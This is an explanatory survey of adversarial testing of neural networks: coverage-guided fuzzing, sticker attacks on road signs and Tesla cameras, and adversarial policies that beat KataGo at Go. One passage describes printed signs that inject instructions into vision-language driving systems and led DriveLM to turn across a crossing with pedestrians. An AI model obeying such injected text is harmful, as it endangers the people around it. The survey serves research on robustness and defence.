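Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust networks with people. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that two networks would label differently, both with high confidence. For example, one network would label a picture a lion and the other would label it a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two labels. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Each network's label predicted it 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed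 to make that network disagree with another, which is no better than chance.

The four networks had to average 50% agreement with people, because exactly one of the two networks compared on each picture could agree with a person. The test could therefore only compare the networks with one another, and none did noticeably better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. The pictures were also not small alterations of real photographs, so the networks had no training against anything like them. Adversarial training had taught these models to ignore changes of up to four brightness levels, but they still responded to much else in a picture differently from people.

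## DeepXplore and TensorFuzz: coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks

A gradient attack searches around one image at a time. It can show that a network fails near a photograph of a cat, but not how much of the network's behaviour the tester has seen or which kinds of input still need testing. Software engineers usually answer these questions by measuring coverage, and in 2017 a group from Columbia and Lehigh universities adapted this method to neural networks.

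*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that a few inputs are enough to reach full code coverage of a neural network. For each of fifteen networks, ten random inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code but strongly activated only 0.3 to 33.1% of the neurons. Neurons are the small units that make up a network's layers. Each one combines the signals it receives into a single number, its output, and passes it on.

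### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $t$ the threshold, then

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Take a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and has only four neurons between its input and its output. Suppose each neuron responds to one visible thing. (This is a simplification, since many real neurons don't match anything that a person could name.) With a threshold of 0.5, three pictures might give these outputs:

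| Picture | "Wheel" | "Red" | "Nose" | "Eye" | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2 of 4 |
| Face | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 of 4 |
| Clown | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4 of 4 |

Pei and colleagues used a clown's red nose to illustrate the kind of rare input that a network might mistake for a car and that ordinary testing would miss. But if a tester has already tried a red car and a face, adding a clown does not raise neuron coverage, the measure they proposed, so the tester has no reason to look for one. This is true even though the clown is the only one of the three pictures with both a nose and a lot of red.

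### Making networks disagree

DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with differential testing. It starts from a seed that several networks all assign to the same class, $c$, and picks one of them, $F_j$, at random to be the odd one out. It also picks a neuron $n$ that no input has activated yet. Then it changes the seed step by step, using the gradient to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \; - \; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \; + \; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

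Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen unused neuron. The first two terms reward disagreement, the third rewards new coverage, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their relative weights. Suppose three networks give a picture "car" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the third network is the one chosen to disagree, and the neuron's output is 0.2. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.82. Suppose that some steps later the scores are 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3 and the neuron's output is 0.7. The total is now 1.42, and the third network classifies the picture as a face. DeepXplore saves the picture and moves on to another seed.

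The method needs no correct labels, so it can make changes that people would notice. The team allowed only changes that could plausibly happen: a brighter or darker picture, a rectangle blocking part of the view, or black specks like dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, the team let the search only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components.

DeepXplore tested three networks for each of five datasets, with 2,000 seed inputs per network. For the image networks in this test, it changed only the brightness.

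| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from camera images | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

On average, DeepXplore found one such input per second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. That case clearly shows brittleness, but some of the others may not. The brightness rule limited the kind of change but not its size, so some pictures may have been too dark or too bright for a fair test.

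DeepXplore's inputs also improved retraining. The team labeled 100 of them by a majority vote of the networks, added them to the 60,000 training images for three digit classifiers, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The paper lists the three networks at 98.3 to 99.0% accuracy, which leaves at most 1.7 points to gain, so the 3% figure presumably comes from a different starting point.

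DeepXplore misses mistakes that all the networks share, and it has difficulty finding inputs on which near-identical networks disagree. It took 616 steps on average to find such an input for two digit classifiers that differed by 100 training images, and found none within 1,000 steps when they differed by one image.

### Distance instead of a threshold

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) is closer to AFL. It runs the same loop, except that the tester defines what counts as a failure. The loop works only if coverage is hard to exhaust. Odena and Goodfellow cited an earlier finding that 25 random MNIST digits bring neuron coverage close to 100%, after which it can no longer guide the fuzzer.

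That finding depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images together covered only 57.7 to 83.6% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' digit classifiers. But a higher threshold wouldn't solve the clown problem, because the measure would still treat each neuron separately.

TensorFuzz instead records the outputs of a group of neurons and treats them as the coordinates of a point. An input counts as new coverage if its point is farther than a set distance from the nearest stored point. Suppose the group has two neurons, the stored points are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1), and the set distance is 0.3. An input at (0.3, 0.8) is 0.14 from the first point, so TensorFuzz discards it. An input at (0.7, 0.8) is 0.51 from the nearest point, so TensorFuzz keeps it. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would discard both inputs because each neuron has already exceeded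 0.5 on some earlier input, even though the two neurons have never done so on the same input.

Without the distance threshold, nearly every mutation would count as new, because almost any change to an image shifts the outputs a little. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the network's last layer or the one before it.

The first TensorFuzz experiment looked for numerical errors, which are about as close as a neural network comes to crashing. The researchers trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could return "not a number", the result of operations like dividing zero by zero. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in MNIST triggered the fault. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient attack would have been hard to apply, since there is no obvious way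 to measure how close an ordinary output is to "not a number".

The second experiment compared a classifier with a compressed version of itself. Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow cut the numbers in a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz then found variants on which the two versions disagreed. Random search, given the same number of mutations, found no new disagreements. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4, which is a large change if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, but the researchers judged that nearly all such images still had a clear class.

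In a third test, TensorFuzz and random search ran for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Both made the model repeat itself, but TensorFuzz got it to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to produce one.

Coverage-guided fuzzing clearly beat random search here, but coverage may not have been the reason. TensorFuzz mutates inputs it has already mutated, so it can produce inputs far from its seeds. If the random search mutated only the original seeds, a fuzzer that chose at random which inputs to keep might also have beaten it. The paper describes the random search too briefly to tell whether it was limited in this way.

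### Does more coverage find more faults?

The DeepXplore paper includes a small test of the central assumption. Pei and colleagues ran their search on 2,000 digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements in every pair of runs, from 2,394 to 2,114 in total. They considered this a good trade because the inputs were more diverse, and a few different failures are worth more than a thousand near-copies of one. The argument is reasonable, but they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its seed, and images can all be far from their seeds and still resemble one another.

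*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) raised a more basic doubt about whether coverage helps find errors. If a criterion divides a network's possible internal states into many small regions, adversarial examples turn up throughout those regions, while natural inputs occupy very few. A search designed to cause errors will therefore find many, whichever regions it explores. The paper's preliminary experiments suggested that earlier studies had credited coverage with successes that came from the adversarial search.

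A year later, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest test, reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They altered sets of 100 images with two gradient attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack that penalized uneven activity within a layer, which pushed quiet neurons to become more active. They varied the term's weight and the other settings to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks, of which four read digits, two classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two steer cars. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three properties a tester might want.

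| Property | Strongly positive (0.7 or more) | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altered images that fooled the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images were | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Both strong correlations in the first row, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit network under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under projected gradient descent, the corresponding figures for that network were −0.16 and −0.10. Most correlations with attack success were weak, whether positive or negative, so the study is better evidence that testers learn little from coverage than that coverage does harm.

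The design may also have made coverage look worse than it is. An attack that must activate quiet neurons as well as fool the network will tend to fool it less often. The average success rate was 65% when the coverage term had no weight and 35% at the highest weight. However, any fuzzer that pursues coverage faces some of the same trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they did not call it useless.

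Neuron coverage depends heavily on the chosen threshold, whereas line coverage in ordinary software needs no threshold because a line of code either runs or doesn't. In the same study, the unaltered images covered 85.6% of neurons on average at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, and 1.2% at 0.75.

At the same conference, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided searches with gradient attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They found the coverage-driven method less effective, according to a follow-up by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

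### Better criteria, or a different purpose

Supporters of coverage have replied in two ways. One is to blame the original measure and build a better one. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides it into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's training range of 0 to 10 is split into ten equal sections, outputs of 0.5, 3.2 and 3.9 cover two of them. Another DeepGauge criterion counts outputs outside the training range. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter as a fuzzer that picks seeds at random and uses these finer measures to guide its search.

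Other criteria are based on how much neurons contribute to the network's decisions. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) identifies the most important components and uses them to assess a test set's semantic diversity. Surprise coverage uses distance, as TensorFuzz does, but measures it from the training data.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a successor called Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold to set. For each layer, it averages measures of how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, then adds up these averages across layers. The team reported that NLC outperformed earlier criteria.

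Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower the NLC score. Suppose two inputs produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original tests. Yuan's team had proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it ends at 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but at 62.5 if 5 and −5 do. On real networks, Kim and colleagues saw differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

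The other reply is that critics have judged coverage by the wrong standard. Kim and colleagues, who are themselves critical of NLC, argue that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a crash covers much less code than a thorough suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a set of only adversarial examples might constantly fool a network but leave most ordinary situations untested. On this view, a low correlation between coverage and attack success is unsurprising.

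This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but it loses the main reason for using coverage in a fuzzer. In an ordinary program, breadth matters because a test can't trigger a bug in a line it never runs. Nobody has shown that faults go undetected in the same way when neurons stay inactive, and the fault in the clown case would lie in a combination of neurons that separate tests had already activated. Some measures count combinations, but the number of combinations grows very quickly, and a single layer of 4,096 neurons has over eight million pairs.

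### Coverage in language models

Nearly all this evidence comes from image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama. They treated the outputs of the two main kinds of component in each layer as neurons, and averaged each output over all the words in a text. Averaging makes the calculation manageable, but it could hide a neuron's strong reaction to a single word.

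Their main experiment includes a control that many earlier studies lacked. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered versions that it misclassified. Coverage rose under nearly every criterion, which is the result usually cited in favour of coverage. Then they replaced the misclassified texts with 5,000 similarly altered texts that the model still classified correctly, and coverage rose almost as much. In Llama-type models, the share of neurons pushed outside their training range grew by 22.1 percentage points with the misclassified texts and by 21.6 with the correctly classified ones.

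Across all criteria and types of model, errors added only about 0.3 points more to coverage than harmless changes did. (The paper gives the average as 0.32% in its abstract and 0.28% in its results.) The difference doesn't seem to be pure chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 testable comparisons. But coverage rose mostly because the text was new, and the extra increase from errors is far too small for a fuzzer to use in choosing which inputs to keep.

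Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of model type and criterion, it tracked how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 it tracked how evenly they were divided among classes. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide test generation, the number of successful attacks rose by 3 to 5%, which they considered too small a gain to justify monitoring so many neurons.

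The dispute has therefore shifted, but researchers still don't agree that coverage finds faults. Some still argue for it by analogy with code, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) does. A more modest claim now has better support: coverage can help a tester notice when a test set is repetitive. The evidence for this comes from models that are fairly small by the standards of 2026, and measuring coverage requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial chatbots seldom have.

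## Stickers on road signs: tests on cars and cameras

An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign has less control over the image than one who can edit the image file. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, as does the lighting. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and a change of a few brightness levels may be too faint for a camera to record. The network is also only one part of a car, which may have radar, a map and a driver.

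Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that altered pictures could still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a phone. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car sees a sign from many distances. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss the signs. They printed the altered images on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

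With their repeated gradient attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect, though this is a rather weak test because YOLO was missing most of the unaltered signs by then. Greater distance didn't always help the detector, since a coarser pattern, made against a sign classifier, worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Each pattern seemed to have its own working range, and Lu and his co-authors asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most viewpoints.

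### Searching over many views

An answer came within weeks. Athalye and colleagues introduced a method called expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). An ordinary attack looks for the change that works best on one image. This one looks for the change that works best on average over many simulated views of the same object:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[J(f(t(x+\delta)), y^*)\right].$$

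Here $x$ is the object's appearance, $\delta$ is the change to it, $f$ is the network, and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a view drawn at random from a collection $T$, which might include closer, more distant, tilted and darker views. The loss $J$ is low when the network confidently assigns the label $y^*$. At each step, the attack draws a batch of views and adjusts $\delta$ to lower their average loss.

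Suppose one sticker pattern makes a network score a stop sign as "speed limit" at 0.95 from 5 metres, 0.10 from 10 metres and 0.05 from 20 metres. Another pattern scores 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60. An attack that considers only the view from 5 metres will choose the first pattern, although the second produces the wrong label at all three distances. An attack that averages the scores over the three distances will choose the second, which averages 0.58 against 0.37. Athalye's team used this averaging method to make the first three-dimensional objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints.

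Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar method to road signs. They used real photographs as well as simulated views, because simulations can miss physical effects. They also confined the changes to the sign, shaped some of them like graffiti, and penalized colours that a printer can't reproduce.

The team trained two sign classifiers, one on American signs and one mostly on German signs, and tried to make them classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the laboratory test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

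| Classifier | Alteration to the stop sign | Laboratory success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | Not reported |
| American signs | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Moving the camera was therefore no longer much of a defence. But the attackers had the advantage of knowing the networks' weights and cropping the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. With rougher, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. They still produced some wrong label 90% of the time on the first and 100% on the second.

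A car's camera images aren't cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector that can find the sign in a whole street scene. Lu's group tried the altered signs on detectors and gave the result in the title of its next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Two months later, three members of the group, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they had built physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, although this took large changes. Eykholt's team also adapted its stickers to fool the YOLO detector.

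### Two tests on Teslas

Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab in China tested a commercial car, a Tesla Model S, in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They had already used ordinary software flaws to break into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, so they could feed pictures to its neural networks and read the outputs.

One network uses a camera image to decide whether it is raining and the wipers should start. The researchers couldn't compute its gradients, and every try took at least a second, so they used a search that keeps 50 candidate patterns and moves them towards the best found so far. The search found a hard-to-see change that raised the rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, but they couldn't reproduce it in front of a real camera. They started again with coarser patterns on a television screen, using the car's reactions to guide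 the search, and got the wipers to come on in dry weather.

In its lane tests, Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make the car miss a lane line. This worked only with patches that a driver would notice, so the lab concluded that lane recognition was robust. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. The lab then tried to make the car detect a false line by sticking a few small markers on the road at an intersection. The system treated them as a continuation of the lane line, and the car steered into the oncoming lane. Training a network to recognize lanes from sparse markings may also make it easier to fool with a few false ones.

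Keen Lab reported its findings to Tesla and published the company's replies. Tesla called the television test unrealistic and noted that automatic wipers were still a beta feature. It said the lane result was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can always take over with the steering wheel or brakes. Keen Lab had also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, and Tesla replied that updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main flaw behind that attack. Tesla mentioned no change to the lane or rain networks in its replies.

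Relying on the driver works only if the driver has time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface caused lane departures before a driver could react.

The security company McAfee tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both of which read speed limits with a Mobileye camera. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how the researchers designed stickers to fool their own classifier and then showed them to the cars. Four stickers on a 35 mph sign made the camera read 85. The team kept removing stickers, and the camera still misread the sign when only a two-inch strip of black tape remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The commercial camera was easier to fool than the laboratory classifier, and fooling it required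 no optimization.

The wrong number appeared on the driver's display. When the driver double-tapped a lever to set cruise control to the posted limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the testers braked well before it got there. McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published its findings in February 2020. Neither company had announced a plan to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such signs, and the tape did not seem to fool a 2020 car in what McAfee called very limited testing. In a statement carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. A map with the correct limit could have exposed this error, but the 2016 cars were already acting on the camera's reading.

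### Cars that remember signs

An attack's success on one model of car is weak evidence that other models are vulnerable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against a commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, made by leading brands in the United States.

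Wang's team chose three published attacks for hiding signs from detectors, including one from Eykholt's team. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks. They computed each pattern on two public detectors, then showed it to the cars on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They couldn't inspect the cars' software. They tested 30 combinations, running each three times.

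Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One attack had a reported transfer rate of 89.8% and had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. The team informed all the manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which car was vulnerable.

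Part of the explanation may be that many cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Because such a car can store a sign after a single clear glimpse, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once.

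Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch $i$ with probability $f_i$. The chances of success for the whole approach are then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it keeps the real sign hidden throughout about 3% of the time and makes the fake one register at least once about 97% of the time. Averaging the results over all frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied the formula to printed stop signs, using white-box attacks and typical road speeds.

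| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six combinations the team tried on it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded does remember signs. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but a pattern that fools a camera at 20 metres will probably work better than average at 15. If so, the true chance of hiding a sign is higher than the table shows.

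The low test speed may also have made the attacks less successful. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, taking about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 mph, a car covers that distance in under four seconds and has far fewer chances to detect the sign. The low success rate also applies only to hiding signs. By the same formula, detectors the attacker had never seen would still register fake signs made with the SIB method 64.2% of the time, but the team didn't test fake signs on the four cars.

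### From a wrong reading to a wrong turn

A component failure, such as reading a 35 mph sign as 85, becomes a vehicle failure only if it makes the car do something wrong. In McAfee's test, the misread sign only changed a number on a display until the driver used it to set the cruise control. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), an earlier paper from Wang's group, examined how component failures affect a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. According to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, it found that attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the driving. Other parts of the car may also compensate. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses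 a stop sign will still brake for cross traffic.

That safeguard depends on the car judging distance correctly. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that black and white stripes can make a camera system misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Systems with two cameras estimate distance from how far an object shifts between the two views. If every stripe looks the same, the software can match a stripe in one view with its neighbour in the other and get the distance wrong.

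Some newer designs also have fewer separate parts to catch an error, because a single network turns camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For one planner, a single patch design raised the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patch never made the planner leave the road or drive the wrong way.

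An attacker who can react to the car has more control. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle drove ahead of the target and displayed patches on its rear, changing them as the target responded. In simulation, it led the target to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. These were failures of the whole simulated vehicle, since the target had to follow it for the entire journey. The researchers also used a small physical car, but no production car.

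Driving systems based on vision-language models, which process both pictures and words, can also take the text on a sign as an instruction, a form of prompt injection. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used a language model to search for effective wording, then adjusted the colours, size and position of the text. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research driving system. In one case, DriveLM chose to turn left across an occupied crossing even though it had recognized the pedestrians. Small changes in colour could determine whether the same word worked, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

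The researchers also got printed signs to work on a small robotic vehicle. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* cautions that the study used GPT-4o and InternVL, general-purpose models that differ from the specialized vision systems in cars on sale. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* notes a large gap between the two models in the driving tests. The 81.8% figure also counts a model's decisions, not the movements of a car with its own emergency brake. The researchers came closer to a whole-vehicle test with a simulated drone that had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. When its choices controlled its flight, a sign led it to the unsafe roof 92% of the time.

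## Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go leaves testers little room to dispute whether a failure counts. The rules are exact, every position in a game comes from legal moves, and the oracle is who won. The best programs also play far better than any person, so nobody can blame a loss on general weakness. With cars and classifiers, testers often disagree, because an altered photograph may have become hard for anyone to read, or another part of the car might have corrected the error.

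In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses these to search through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps, called visits, before each move. The team estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and better than any human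 beyond about 128 visits.

### Training an opponent for one program

An adversarial policy is a strategy designed to make an opponent play badly. Researchers had already trained such policies against simulated humanoid robots, but those robots were not very capable, which might have explained their failures. Testing a policy against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, was a way to rule out that explanation.

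Wang's team trained a small network from random weights by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the small network searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients.

A randomly initialized network loses almost every game against full-strength KataGo, which gives it little to learn from. The team therefore started the network against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the network was winning often enough, they moved to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search. Like the saved inputs in AFL, this let the network build on partial progress.

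Training the first opponent took the equivalent of about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass. Human players would then have agreed that the opponent's scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won, but under the computer rules, the territory around those stones did not count for KataGo. KataGo had trained under these rules, so the losses were genuine, but they are weak evidence of how well it judges a fight. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. The rule also created a new weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions, and another opponent learned to set those up.

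The team then trained a second opponent against the patched program. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is about six years on a single GPU and roughly 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows the second opponent's results against unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
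| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search does help. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them when given 500,000. But in five positions taken from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

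The opponent is otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the opponent, so the 97% win rate doesn't mean that the team built a stronger Go program. The opponent may have played slightly below its best against people, since it still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo.

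Simpler tests would not have revealed the weakness. The team also tried opponents that played random legal moves, stayed near the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games when KataGo had black and did no search, but none of them did well once KataGo searched with as few as four visits.

### Groups that form a ring

In a typical win, the opponent places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Instead, it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the opponent captures the ring, sometimes until one move before.

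David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that this happens because the network may count a ring's liberties more than once. The network passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer after layer, so information in a ring can travel round and return to where it started. Suppose the ring has three liberties and the stones surrounding it have five. The ring will run out of liberties first, so its owner needs to act. A network that counted the three liberties twice would get six and treat the ring as safe.

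This is a hypothesis, but there is good evidence that the ring itself is the problem. Wang's team took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The change didn't affect which groups would survive, who was winning or what the best next moves were, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

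People transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method from the opponent's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and until then nobody had known a player could produce them so reliably.

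### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022. He hand-picked positions with rings and started about 0.08% of the self-play games from them. By May 2023 the original opponent had stopped winning against KataGo with search. Wang's team trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. It had become more specialized, since its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

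Several of the same researchers then studied defences more systematically. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined Wu's continued retraining and two defences of their own. They attacked each defence adaptively, by training new opponents against the finished program. In the table, "computation" is the total used to train the opponent, as a share of the total used to train the program it attacked.

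| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
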